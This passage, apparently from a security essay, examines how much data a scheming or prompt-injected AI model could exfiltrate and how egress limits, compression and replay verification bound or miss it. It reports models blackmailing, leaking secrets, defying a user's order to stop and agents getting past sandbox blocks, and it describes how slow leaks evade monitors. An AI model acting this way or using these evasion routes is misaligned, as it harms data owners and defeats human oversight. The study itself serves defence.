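The first row is important because the experiment resembles prompt injection, in that an outsider emails a request and the model complies. If the request alone had caused the leaks, the control version should have produced them too, because an outsider also asked for confidential information there, but the model had no conflict with the company. Across all 16 models, the control produced a single leak, by Llama 4 Maverick. The instruction in the last row reduced leaking by only about a fifth, so a defender should not treat a written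 rule as a limit on what a model could leak.

The obvious objection is that the scenario was contrived. Anthropic acknowledged that the researchers had left the models a choice between failure and harm, whereas real workplaces usually offer other options. They had also placed the important facts close together, which may have encouraged models to use them, and had repeatedly revised the scenarios to make harmful behaviour more likely in two Claude models. Willison called another scenario in the study, in which a model could let an executive die, "particularly contrived".

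Artificial scenarios can also make models behave better. In a blackmail scenario from the same study, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to decide whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of runs where it stated that it was a test. Anthropic warned that a model's stated reasoning may not show what it believes. Even so, the scenarios' artificiality does not establish that real rates would be lower. It does mean that nobody should use 57 or 96 per cent as a forecast for an office assistant. Anthropic knew of no such behaviour in real use at the time.

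The experiment's rates measure how often a model chose to leak under pressure, but they don't help bound how much it could get past a safeguard. The experiment supplied a willing receiver and an open channel, which may be the two things a model adversary would find hardest to get. The models could email the blueprints directly, without having to hide or divide them.

Results for newer models are mixed. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) write in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, so they looked for other failures in more recent models. In one scenario, GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of a fictional founder who was closing his company and hiding a $35,000 payment to himself. In some runs, the model helped him hide the payment. In another run, it sent facts from his files to the lawyer handling the closure.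 It later warned investors not to rely on his figures, although he had told it to stop acting.

Most people would find this motive more sympathetic than helping a commercial rival, but the model still leaked private information by sending it to outsiders against its user's instructions. An organisation therefore cannot assume that only a malicious model would disclose its data. Lynch and colleagues point out that a model may also be wrong about its user's guilt.

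Researchers also found models that coached people to disclose confidential information themselves. A bound that counts only traffic from the model's own tools would miss such a leak, because the data can leave through a person who has permission to see it and somewhere to send it.

These results do not give a reliable rate of leaking. The researchers searched for failures, adapted scenarios to particular models and ran each model 20 times when they measured frequency. Their figures for the founder scenario count runs in which a model tampered with records, not leaks. A model may have done well only because its scenario suited it.

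The objection about fictional companies doesn't apply to the real incidents, but they differ from leaks by a scheming model in other ways. Anthropic found that the Claude models in its four incidents never pursued goals beyond their assigned task, worked with other agents or tried to hide evidence. They took other people's data to finish an exercise, whereas a scheming model would send data out for its own hidden ends. In a simulated repeat of the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time, and only after stating that their surroundings were simulated.

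Better training and safeguards can make attempts rarer. OpenAI found that, in the test behind its incident, its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and supporting software of its public product. But making attempts rarer does not change how many bits one successful attempt could carry, and one attempt may be enough to leak a small secret.

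### How defenders can still use the catalogue

The catalogue of human-directed leaks is incomplete, and each case sets only a lower bound, but it still has practical uses. First, it can serve as a list of tests. A defender can try each published route on the company's own system without the planted text, replacing the model with a simple program that sends a harmless marker. This tests whether the route is open, separately from whether a particular model would take it. If the marker does not arrive, that version of the route is closed.

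The catalogue also gives a lower bound on the model's capability. If an open route can deliver a 64-character key in one web address, a claim that the assistant can leak at most 100 bits per request is wrong. To keep the 100-bit limit, a defender has to show what blocks that route in this system. The defender can't rely on the model's inexperience, because its training data may include the same public reports the defender has read.

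Finally, the catalogue can help check whether a claimed boundary is real. In EchoLeak and SearchLeak, human researchers found that permitted Microsoft services could forward data to an attacker. The OpenAI agents, working unsupervised, got online through the same kind of weakness. Their isolated machines could use the package service, which had its own internet access, and the agents found ways to make it send requests for them.

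If a supplier promises that a system has no internet access, the defender should therefore ask what each service within the system's reach can contact. For example, OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about in early July but kept the package service, and agents were back online by 8 July. After 20 July it removed the service from that research environment.

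## Limiting how much can leave

OpenAI's agents got back online in July because the company had blocked only the routes it knew about. A limit on total volume doesn't require a list of routes. If everything that leaves a system passes through a meter that lets out at most B bits a day, no sender can leak more than B bits a day, whichever channels it finds and however it encodes the data.

For the log₂ N ceiling to hold, N has to count everything the outsider can tell apart, such as when a message arrives and whether it stops early. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), a proposal from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, therefore includes message timing in the total.

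### Counting every exit

The published leaks are a good test of whether a meter covers every way data can leave. If a company had metered only the web requests that Copilot's tools made, it would have missed EchoLeak, where the employee's browser sent the data; the ReLeak flaw in which a background service sent it; and any leak through name lookups.

A meter on everything the model writes would do better, because in EchoLeak the data first left the model as part of an answer. But a model can write a one-line command that makes a program copy an entire mailbox to another server, and the meter then counts a few hundred bits while the program sends gigabytes. The metered boundary therefore has to enclose the model, the secret, and every program that can read the secret.

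Companies can also be wrong about where their boundary is, as OpenAI was about its package service. The misconfigured environment in Anthropic's tests belonged to a third party, according to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), so a limit on Anthropic's own network might not have counted traffic from that environment.

A person can carry a terabyte out of a building on a small drive without using the network. Redwood Research therefore proposed a data centre with a single entrance, searches of everyone who leaves, and several independent meters on the outgoing cables. The cables would be too slow to carry a model's weights out quickly, so some protection would remain if the meters failed.

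### A model that can only choose a label

Counting what can leave is much easier when the output is very narrow. *Privacy-Friendly Cohort Determination* (Tiwari, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for advertising. Companies that sell to other businesses want to know roughly what job a website's visitor has. A small classifier in the visitor's browser, much simpler than a language model, guesses the person's seniority and job function, and the size and industry of their employer. The designers assume that the classifier could turn malicious, because the vendor updates it every week and websites cannot see what has changed.

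The system has three parts:

- The model runs in a sealed part of the browser without network access. It can only pass its four guesses to a second program, the bridge.
- The bridge checks each guess against a fixed list and changes some of them at random. It releases at most one set of labels per site per week.
- A collector in the web page adds the labels to the page's request for an advert.

Suppose a label has C possible values. The bridge keeps the model's choice with probability p, and otherwise picks one of the other values, each with probability q = (1 − p)/(C − 1). The most that this label can carry is

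log₂ C − H(p, q, …, q)

where H is the entropy of the noise and q appears C − 1 times. Seniority has five values and p is 0.83. Without noise it could carry log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. The noise removes 0.98 of these and leaves 1.34. The four labels have separate noise, so their capacities add up.

| Label | Possible values | Chance that the bridge keeps the model's choice | Capacity in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
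| Employer size | 4 | 87% | 1.24 |
| Seniority | 5 | 83% | 1.34 |
| Job function | 10 | 69% | 1.45 |
| Industry | 20 | 51% | 1.26 |

The total is about 5.3 bits per site per week. At that rate, a malicious model would need more than three weeks to send an 18-bit browser fingerprint, a set of technical details that helps identify a visitor. A 256-bit key would take 49 weeks.

The 5.3-bit figure is a Shannon capacity, so it limits reliable messages over many weeks and has the weakness that Smith pointed out. The labels have 4 × 5 × 10 × 20 = 4,000 possible combinations, and all four pass through the bridge unchanged about 26 per cent of the time. If the model used them to send a random secret with 4,000 possible values, an observer who assumed the first week's labels were unchanged would guess the secret correctly about 26 per cent of the time, compared with one time in 4,000 without the labels.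 By Smith's min-entropy measure, this is a leak of about 10 bits. A defender who worries about single guesses should use that figure, and one who doesn't trust the noise at all should use log₂ 4,000, or about 12 bits.

The bound relies on the bridge and the collector, which together are a few hundred lines of code. They rarely change, so people can review them and websites can require the reviewed version. The bound also relies on the browser, which enforces the seal, and on the website's owner, who controls the page, but it does not rely on the model.

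The model can reach the outside only through the bridge, but Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge that timing channels remain. The formula counts only labels, so if a malicious model could delay or withhold a label, a defender would have to count those outcomes too. The limit also applies to each site separately, so ten sites could together receive 53 bits a week about the same visitor if their owners had another way to match the visits.

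With the noise, the industry label is right only about half the time, even if the model is perfect. Advertisers know the probabilities, so they can correct their totals across many visitors, but they can't correct the label for any one person.

A language model could work under similar limits if it only sorted things into categories. Suppose a company uses one to mark invoices as "pay", "query" or "reject". Each mark carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. But 1,000 invoices a day would still allow about 1,585 bits, enough for six keys, so the company would need to limit the number of marks as well as the options for each one.

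### Traffic limits for model weights

Most AI products need to produce far more than a label, and a limit that leaves room for ordinary text is useful mainly for protecting very large files, most obviously model weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, examines how to protect them. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) cites that report for the idea of egress limiting, which means restricting the total number of bits that leave a data centre.

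Anthropic adopted a version of this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which restrict the flow of data out of the computing environments that hold the weights. Anthropic called them experimental, unlike many of the other controls it introduced at the time. It expected the limits to become low enough that even an attacker who had compromised much of the system would find it very difficult to steal the weights before anyone noticed. An early benefit was that Anthropic had to work out how data was leaving its internal systems, which is necessary for counting the exits.

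In February 2026 Anthropic made the more modest claim that the controls make the theft of "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. It published no figure for the limit, so outsiders cannot calculate how long a theft would take.

Anthropic designed this level of protection for most attackers outside government, but excluded "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights. A scheming model running on those systems would resemble such an insider more than an outside hacker. The controls may well slow the model down, but Anthropic has not presented them as an upper bound on what the model could take.

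The time a limit provides is easy to calculate. The table assumes one terabyte of weights and a thief who uses the entire limit every day.

| Daily limit | Time to send one terabyte | 256-bit keys that fit into one day's limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte | 1 day | 31 billion |
| 100 gigabytes | 10 days | 3.1 billion |
| 10 gigabytes | 100 days | 310 million |
| 1 gigabyte | 2.7 years | 31 million |
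| 100 megabytes | 27 years | 3.1 million |

These limits only delay a theft, so somebody still has to notice and stop it. A limit that delays a theft by one day would be useless to a company that needs a week to notice, as OpenAI did with Hugging Face, but a 100-day delay would leave plenty of time.

The theft would take less time if the thief could compress the weights. If a terabyte could be compressed to a sixteenth of its size, stealing it under the 10-gigabyte daily limit would take about six days instead of 100. The limit also has to apply to the whole data centre, because 2,000 servers each capped at 500 megabytes a day could together send the full terabyte in a day.

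Disconnecting the machines from outside networks would be an even stricter limit. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that this might eventually be necessary. According to its published safety roadmap, by May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype isolated environments, mainly to find out how much they would reduce productivity, and planned to run some models in such environments soon. It had given less attention to the physical security they would need.

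### Making room by compressing answers

A company cannot set its limit below the amount of data it has to send to customers. In a 2026 post, *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, Rinberg guesses that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day and that a leading model's weights also take up about a terabyte. A limit that let all the text through would therefore allow enough data out to copy the weights in about a day. One reader of the post thought both numbers could be as high as 10 terabytes, which would still give about a day.

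Another reader asked whether someone would notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours. The objection is fair because a thief who used the whole limit would leave no room for customers' answers. A thief who could safely take only a tenth of the traffic would need ten days. But that estimate depends on how well the company detects tampering, for example by replay verification, whereas the one-day figure holds even without any monitoring.

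The company can lower the limit if honest answers take up less space. In Redwood Research's design, the valuable model runs in an inner data centre, and an outer one communicates with users. Both have a copy of a weaker model that the company could tolerate losing. As the valuable model writes an answer, the weaker model predicts each token, and the inner data centre sends only the information missing from the prediction. A token to which the weaker model assigned a probability of one half takes about 1 bit to send, and one to which it assigned a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes about 10. The outer data centre makes the same predictions and uses the bits to rebuild the exact text. Users' questions and the drafts that the model discards don't have to be sent out.

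A model trained on text doesn't help much in predicting another model's weights, so the weights don't compress as text does. The bound doesn't depend on the compression being done honestly, because the meter counts every bit even if someone takes over the inner data centre and sends other data through the link.

Rinberg and colleagues measured how far text can be compressed, using the ratio of compressed size to original size. On real conversations between people and chatbots, a general model achieved a ratio of 0.18. Adding a small set of weights trained on the right topic halved the ratio to 0.09. When software chose the topic from the user's question alone, the ratio was 0.10.

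Asking the large model to rewrite its answer as briefly as possible, then compressing the rewrite, gave ratios between 0.034 and 0.039 on competition mathematics problems. These were about half the ratios from compression alone, but the user received the rewrite instead of the original text.

In Rinberg's example, these methods extend the time it takes to steal the weights from one day to about 5 days with a general model, 10 with a model adapted to the topic, and 20 with rewriting. The gain is less useful for smaller files. In another of his examples, an organisation runs a public model with 100 megabytes of private extra weights and sends out a gigabyte of data a day. A thief could take the private weights in 2.4 hours without compression, and in about a day with the best exact method.

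### Ten yes-or-no answers

The most extreme method in the same study resembles the game Twenty Questions. It used two of Anthropic's models, the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the large Claude Opus 4.5:

1. Haiku attempts a problem.
2. Haiku writes ten yes-or-no questions about its own solution.
3. Opus answers them, at one bit each.
4. Haiku uses the answers to revise its solution.

A second copy of Haiku inside the data centre can work out what the first copy will ask, so the questions don't need to be sent in. Only ten bits leave the data centre, while a full Opus answer to a competition mathematics problem takes about 18,000 bits before compression.

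The researchers took problems that Haiku had got wrong and Opus could solve, and counted how many Haiku got right after using the protocol. Haiku solved between 23 and 72 per cent of these on the easier problem sets and between 7 and 38 per cent on the harder ones. But thinking again might have helped Haiku no matter who answered its questions, so the researchers ran a control in which Haiku answered them itself.

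| Problems | Number | Recovered when Haiku answered its own questions | Recovered when Opus answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 110 | 19.1% | 23.3% |
| Algebra | 85 | 28.6% | 27.5% |
| Geometry | 51 | 28.1% | 37.3% |
| Number theory | 12 | 66.7% | 72.2% |
| Science, multiple choice | 15 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Competition mathematics (harder) | 34 | 10.8% | 6.9% |
| Short programs (harder) | 44 | 36.4% | 37.9% |
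| Expert questions (harder) | 206 | 6.5% | 7.9% |

The control did nearly as well, with a simple average across the eight rows of about 30 per cent, compared with 32 per cent with Opus. Most of the improvement therefore came from making Haiku check its own work, which requires no bits from Opus. Opus's answers helped most in geometry, where they added nine points, but in three rows they added nothing or did worse than the control. The 72 per cent figure comes from only 12 problems.

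Opus could also see the correct answer when it replied, an advantage it would lack in practice. Asking 100 questions instead of ten brought only small and inconsistent gains. Haiku's questions often caused the failures. In some cases, it carefully checked every step of a solution whose starting point was wrong. When Opus wrote the questions as well, Haiku recovered 52 per cent of the programming problems, but in a real system those questions would also have to cross the boundary.

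In his post, Rinberg calculates that the protocol would extend the one-day figure to 250 days if it always worked, but he says it is not ready for production. The protocol is more useful as an indication of how little a strong model might need to send to a weaker one, and the result for harder problems suggests the amount is often more than ten bits.

### The cost to users

Demand varies during the day, so a limit close to the average would delay or block honest users' answers at busy times, while a limit set for the busiest hour would let a thief send out extra data at night. Compression adds computing work to every answer and requires the two copies of the weaker model to make exactly the same predictions. Rinberg and colleagues warn that small numerical differences between machines can make the rest of a message unreadable.

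Rewriting and question-asking change what the user receives. The user may not know that a smaller model wrote the final text, or that the rewrite introduced a mistake. The researchers also note that choosing answers that compress well could work against explanations meant to teach and text in several languages, which may be long for good reasons. They tested question-asking only on problems with a correct answer, so nobody knows how well it would work for advice or creative writing.

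### Small secrets under a volume limit

Even the strictest daily limit in the table would leave enough capacity to leak 3.1 million keys a day. A company could lower the limit far enough to protect a single key, but its assistant would then be almost useless. If honest text compresses to one bit per token, a limit of 100 bits a day allows 100 tokens, which is one short paragraph for the whole company.

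The ten-bit protocol doesn't solve this either, because 26 ten-bit answers can leak a whole key. Confidential documents fall between keys and weights in size. They compress as well as honest answers do, so a defender should compare the limit with a document's compressed size.

A volume limit can protect a key only if the output is as narrow as the advertising labels. Suppose a system with that design held a 256-bit key, had one outside observer and leaked nothing through timing. Even at the cautious figure of 12 bits a week, its output would reveal at most 156 bits in 13 weeks. If the company then replaced the key, an attacker with a trillion guesses would have had less than one chance in a billion billion of finding the old key while it still worked.

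## Re-running outputs to detect tampering

Under a volume limit, every bit of an answer has to count as a possible leak. If a company could show that its model would have written the same answer without tampering, a thief could hide far less data in it. Replay verification is meant to show this by re-running the model on logged inputs with the same random seed.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues designed such a check in *Verifying LLM Inference to Prevent Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), before Rinberg's work on compressing answers. The attacker they consider has taken over the server that runs a model, and hides pieces of the model's weights in the answers sent to customers. An accomplice posing as a customer collects the pieces, and the model itself plays no part in the theft.

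### Sampling and seeds

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and ordinary software draws one at random. Suppose an assistant is signing off an email and gives "thanks" a probability of 50 per cent, "regards" 30 per cent and "cheers" 20 per cent. The software can lay these out on a line from 0 to 1, so that "thanks" covers 0 to 0.5, "regards" covers 0.5 to 0.8 and "cheers" covers the rest. It then draws a random number, say 0.62, and writes "regards".

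Computers usually generate these numbers by a fixed procedure from a starting value, called the seed. Anyone who has the model, the input and the seed can therefore work out that the software should have written "regards". If the customer received "cheers", either something went wrong or somebody changed it. Some software instead adds a random amount to each token's score and picks the highest total, but the seed determines that result too.

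A checker who has the seed leaves a thief almost no freedom to choose words. Without the seed, the checker could tell only that "cheers" was a reasonable word, so the thief could choose freely among reasonable words.

### The check, step by step

1. A trusted logging system records each input and output, the seed, and the exact versions of the model and its software.
2. A separate trusted server picks some of these records at random.
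3. The trusted server runs the model over the recorded input and output, and works out which token the seed should have produced at each position.
4. It compares those tokens with the recorded ones, and allows for small numerical differences.
5. The security team investigates answers that differ too much.

In the third step, the server reads the recorded answer instead of generating a new one. If it generated its own, one harmless difference near the start would change the context for every later token, and the two texts would diverge. Reading also lets the model process all the positions at once, which Rinberg and colleagues write is typically 3 to 10 times faster than generating text.

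Random checks work well against a thief who needs many answers. If 1 per cent of answers carry stolen data, checking about 460 answers gives a 99 per cent chance of catching at least one that does. A thief who needs only one answer is much harder to catch. If the company checks one answer in 1,000, a single altered answer has a 99.9 per cent chance of escaping. If the thief can freely choose each token from a vocabulary of about 150,000, each token carries about 17 bits, and the first line of the answer could hold a 256-bit key. To protect keys, the company would have to check every answer before releasing it, an option Rinberg and colleagues mention.

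### Numerical noise

Even without tampering, a re-run does not match the original output perfectly. Computers round their results, so the total of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. That order can change with the type of chip, the software version and the number of requests the machine is processing together.

These tiny differences matter only when the random number falls very close to a boundary. If the re-run gives "thanks" a probability of 0.5002 instead of 0.5000, a random number of 0.62 still produces "regards", but 0.5001 now produces "thanks".

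Such near-ties are uncommon. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper on checking that companies run the models they advertise, found that over 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. Where tokens differed, there were usually only two or three candidates. Rinberg and colleagues separately sent OpenAI's 4o-mini model the same prompt 1,000 times with the same seed and compared the answers token by token. For about 95 per cent of the distinct openings they saw, all the answers sharing that opening continued in the same way.

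The checker has to tolerate this noise, or it would constantly raise false alarms. But a thief can deliberately choose any token the checker would tolerate.

### The accepted-token ceiling

A defender can count how much room this leaves. Let A_t be the number of different tokens that the checker would accept at position t. If it would accept only one, the thief has no choice there and the position carries log₂ 1 = 0 bits. If it would accept two, the position carries at most 1 bit. An answer of n tokens then has at most A₁ × A₂ × … × Aₙ acceptable versions, and the log₂ N ceiling gives

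leakage ≤ log₂ A₁ + log₂ A₂ + … + log₂ Aₙ

This limit holds whatever encoding the thief uses, even if the accomplice has the seed and a copy of the model. But each token changes the context for the next, so a thief can steer towards passages that offer more choices. An upper bound therefore has to use the largest sum among acceptable answers, which may be well above the average for honest answers.

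Suppose the checker accepts two tokens at 2 per cent of positions and only one everywhere else. A 1,000-token answer has 20 positions with a choice, so it can carry at most 20 bits, or 0.02 bits per token. Leaking a 256-bit key would take at least 13 such answers.

Rinberg and colleagues reach the same figure in their Theorem 5.3, which limits leakage to p log₂ q bits per token plus a small margin, where p is the share of positions with a choice and q is the number of acceptable tokens at each. The theorem assumes that the thief cannot search through many possible answers for one with unusually many choices. A company could help ensure this by mixing a secret key into the randomness and requiring the server to generate text at a minimum speed.

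Their Theorem 5.2 covers a stricter design, in which the server must commit to each token before it receives the randomness for the next. This should allow less leakage, but the printed formula gives about 0.86 bits per token for the same example, 43 times as much. The March 2026 revision of the paper still contains it:

log₂ q − h(1 − p) − (1 − p) log₂(q − 1)

Here h is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with the given probability. The mistake seems to be in 1 − p, the chance that the thief has no choice, which is 98 per cent in the example. The formula should use the chance that the accomplice receives the wrong token. When the seed picks between two tokens, it picks the one the thief wanted half the time, so the chance of a wrong token is 49 per cent. With this correction the formula gives about 0.0003 bits. Until the paper is corrected, a defender should use the simpler count and cite neither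 number.

### What the ceiling relies on

The count is only as good as several conditions around it:

- The log has to record what really left the data centre. A thief who can send an unlogged answer, or log a false one, avoids the check.
- The thief must not be able to predict which answers the trusted server will check.
- The thief must not be able to influence the seed, because a chosen seed can steer the output while the re-run still matches. The paper's threat model lets outside customers set seeds, but its appendix on trust rules this out. A defender should follow the appendix.
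- The trusted server has to run its code correctly and must not become a way out itself.
- Nothing may leak through timing or other side effects.

### Tests on four models

Rinberg and colleagues tested the check on four openly available models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 3 to 30 billion weights. They took 500 prompts from a collection of real chatbot conversations and generated answers of up to 500 tokens. The checker labeled a token "safe" if noise could plausibly explain it. Otherwise, it labeled the token "suspicious" if the model had ranked it near the top and "dangerous" if not. The researchers added up the maximum number of bits each token could carry, counting 3 bits for a suspicious token in their main setting and the full 17 or so for a dangerous one.

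For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, a thief could leak less than 0.5 per cent of the maximum. In the paper's example, a service sends out about a terabyte of data each day, and stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one.

The paper gives two false-positive rates for this result. The abstract gives 10⁻², or one honest token in 100 wrongly flagged, while the main text gives 10⁻² per cent, or one in 10,000. The second figure is right, because the paper's graphs show the rate in per cent. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) also read it that way in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. Even at this lower rate, a service that writes 10 million tokens a day would get about 1,000 false flags daily if it checked every token.

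The 0.5 per cent figure also has to be converted into bits per token before it can be applied to a small secret. Cankaya and colleagues point out that it is a share of the 17 bits a freely chosen token could carry, which leaves about 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, leaking a 256-bit key would take 2,560 tokens, or just over five of the longest answers in the test.

The 200-fold slowdown assumes that the thief would otherwise use all 17 bits per token. That would turn the answers into gibberish, which a much simpler filter could catch. A thief who has to write readable text might hide about 1 bit per token, the round figure used earlier. The check would slow that leak by a factor of about ten.

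The number of days depends on the size of the service. Cankaya and colleagues were designing a way for inspectors to monitor data centres under a future AI treaty. They applied the same 0.1 bits per token to a cluster of 200,000 chips. If each chip wrote 2,000 tokens a second, the cluster could leak about 40 megabits a second, enough to send a terabyte in under three days. They describe this as a worst case, in which every chip is fully occupied and the attacker controls all the outputs.

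Rinberg and colleagues tested ordinary conversations and did not search for the prompts that would help a thief most. They say it is still an open question how many choices hostile prompts would allow. Their result therefore estimates the upper limit on leakage for typical traffic, and a defender would need to add a margin for prompts that an accomplice has picked.

### Adding up weak evidence

A patient thief can keep each altered token close to the noise, so that no single answer looks wrong. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, October 2026) presents a way to combine evidence from many answers. Warr also worked on the original check.

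Their monitor looks for mismatches at positions where the seed's choice had a clear lead over the next candidate, because noise rarely overturns a clear lead. From answers that the server wrote while it was known to be honest, they estimated how often an honest answer contains such a mismatch. The monitor then keeps a score that starts at 1. After each answer, it multiplies the score by

1 + λ(A − q)

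A is 1 if the answer contains a mismatch of this kind and 0 otherwise. The number q is a cautious estimate of the honest mismatch rate, and λ sets how sensitive the score is.

Suppose q is 0.1 and λ is 5. A mismatch in an answer multiplies the score by 5.5, and an answer without one halves it. If 10 per cent of answers have a mismatch, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, as in a fair bet. A gambler who makes only fair bets and never borrows has at most one chance in 200 of turning $1 into $200, however long the game lasts. The monitor raises the alarm at 200, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 0.5 per cent. Another 0.5 per cent covers the risk that q is too low. The real monitor averages seven such scores, each for a different size of lead.

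The total risk of 1 per cent covers the monitor's whole life, so a company can check the score after every answer. But this figure applies only while the prompts, model and software resemble those in the trusted period. If the server was already leaking during that period, the monitor would treat that leak as normal.

The researchers tested four models on 1,000 streams of 250 answers each, which they assembled by repeatedly drawing from 250 recorded answers. The weaker of their two simulated attackers did not know the seed. The monitor caught this attacker in every stream, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model, and raised no false alarms on harmless streams.

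The stronger attacker knew the seed and could leak more slowly to avoid attention. Each cell in the table first gives the share of streams in which the monitor raised the alarm within 250 answers. It then gives roughly how many bits the 250 answers could carry at that rate.

| Model | Slowest leak | Middle | Fastest leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0%, 360 bits | 45.9%, 950 bits | 100%, 1,900 bits |
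| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0%, 760 bits | 0%, 1,900 bits | 1.7%, 3,700 bits |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.6%, 1,200 bits | 100%, 2,900 bits | 100%, 5,300 bits |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0%, 480 bits | 0%, 1,200 bits | 0%, 2,100 bits |

Every cell has room for at least one 256-bit key. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the attacker could have sent eight keys without setting off the alarm. Detection may also come too late. The monitor caught the fastest leak from Qwen3-32B after a median of 30 answers, by which time about 640 bits could have leaked, enough for two keys. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues accept that such slow rates may delay the theft of weights but do not protect small secrets.

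The attacker did best on the two models whose harmless answers varied most when re-run. About 1.7 per cent of the tokens in those answers failed to match, compared with about 0.5 per cent for the other two models. These figures come from a test system that handled one request at a time. A busy service might produce more harmless mismatches for an attacker to hide data among.

For comparison, the researchers also tried the earlier three-category rule, raising an alarm at the first dangerous token. This produced an alarm on 98.4 to 100 per cent of harmless streams but on none of the weaker attacker's, because the rule classed that attacker's tokens as no worse than suspicious. The comparison is somewhat harsh, since Rinberg and colleagues had let each company decide how to combine the flags. The false alarms are also consistent with the earlier error rate. A stream of 250 answers contained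 52,000 to 112,000 tokens, so one error in 10,000 tokens would produce about 5 to 11 false flags per stream.

### Removing the noise

If honest re-runs always matched exactly, the checker could accept only one token at every position, and the ceiling would fall to zero. Recent work has made exact matching more realistic. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) found that widely used software gives bit-for-bit identical results when the hardware, software and number of requests in progress stay the same, except in a few routines for compressed models. A company would therefore mainly have to log those conditions, and only the number of requests changes from moment to moment. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of several Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor, so the checker does not need to own the same chips.

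Another approach changes the software so that the number of requests no longer affects the result. *Vosti* (2026) reports that the inference systems vLLM, SGLang and DeepSeek all now have such modes. Estimates of how much this reduces output vary widely. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that an early version from Thinking Machines Lab reduced output by about 61.5 per cent. Cankaya puts the loss at about 20 per cent, and notes that DeepSeek claims very little loss for its version.

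Even with exact matching, data could leak through channels outside the text. For example, the operator of a compromised data centre could cut some answers short and blame faulty hardware. Exact matching would miss this because the remaining tokens would all be correct. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 chips would have about 96 genuine failures a day. If an attacker controlled where that many answers stopped, each could reveal up to 13 bits, for a total of up to about 1,250 bits a day, or nearly five keys.

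### A model that leaks in its honest output

Rinberg and colleagues write in a footnote that their method does not defend against a model that reveals its own weights as "intended behavior". This is the method's most important limit when the model is scheming. Intended behavior here means whatever the model's weights produce when the surrounding software works correctly, even if the developers did not want it, so it includes a scheming model's leak.

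Suppose an assistant has read a password and words its answer to reveal it. The log contains the model version, the seed and the input, which includes the password. The trusted server runs the same weights on the same input, gets the same probabilities and produces the same words. It finds nothing wrong because there was no tampering.

The accepted-token ceiling is still correct in this case, but it measures how much the model can vary its answer to a given input, not how much the answer reveals about that input. Suppose the password is one of 1,024 possibilities and the model would write a different answer for each. If re-runs match exactly, the checker, who can see the password, accepts only one answer, so the ceiling is 0 bits. But an outsider who sees only the answer, and knows which password it goes with, learns all 10 bits.

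The proofs in the paper assume that the input is fixed and that the stolen data is a random string, unconnected to what the model would honestly have written. This reasonably describes a thief who slips extra data into honest answers, but not a model whose honest answer already depends on the secret.

For a scheming model, the upper bound is therefore again the capacity of the output itself. This is log₂ N if the model can write anything, or the smaller entropy bound if its output has to blend in with honest text. With the round figures used earlier, a 1,000-token answer could carry 16,600 bits in the first case and 1,000 bits in the second, compared with 20 bits for the thief in the replay example.

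| Cause of the leak | Does the re-run match? | Limit for an answer that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Someone altered tokens on the server | Only if the changes look like noise | The accepted-token ceiling |
| Planted text told the model to leak | Yes | The capacity of the output |
| The model leaked without being told to | Yes | The capacity of the output |

The second row means that replay would also miss many human-directed leaks. In EchoLeak, the attacker's email was part of Copilot's input, so an exact re-run would have produced the same image address containing the same private data. The newer monitor would miss these leaks too, because it checks for an excess of mismatches and they produce none.

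Replay could still detect a scheming model altering its own output after the software had drawn the tokens. A model could do this if it had administrator access to the server that runs it, like the access OpenAI's agents gained to a research cluster. The replay check would have to be out of the model's reach.

The check is also more useful for weights than for passwords. If the company keeps the weight files out of the model's reach, the model's untampered answers cannot contain a copy. Someone who has taken over the server can read the files, but has to hide the data within the noise. Outsiders could still train an imitation on the model's answers, which Rinberg and colleagues treat as a separate threat. But if a password is in the model's context, the model can put it into an untampered answer and pass the check every time.

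## Which monitoring assumptions fail

Replay verification misses a model's own leak because it checks for tampering and there was none. Other monitoring methods have similar gaps because they rely on assumptions about what a leak looks like, most of which come from defending against human attackers. Before using a monitor to support a bound, a defender has to know which of its assumptions still hold when the model is sending the data.

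### No hostile input to detect

Many defences for AI products, including the classifier that EchoLeak bypassed, try to detect planted instructions before the model acts on them. The assumption is that a leak begins with hostile text, so catching the text prevents the leak.

Lan and colleagues ran their agent 120 times on harmless pages, and it never contacted the server that collected stolen data. They concluded that exfiltration happens only when a prompt injection succeeds. This is a fair conclusion for the small model they tested, which had no reason of its own to contact the server, but a scheming model would have such a reason.

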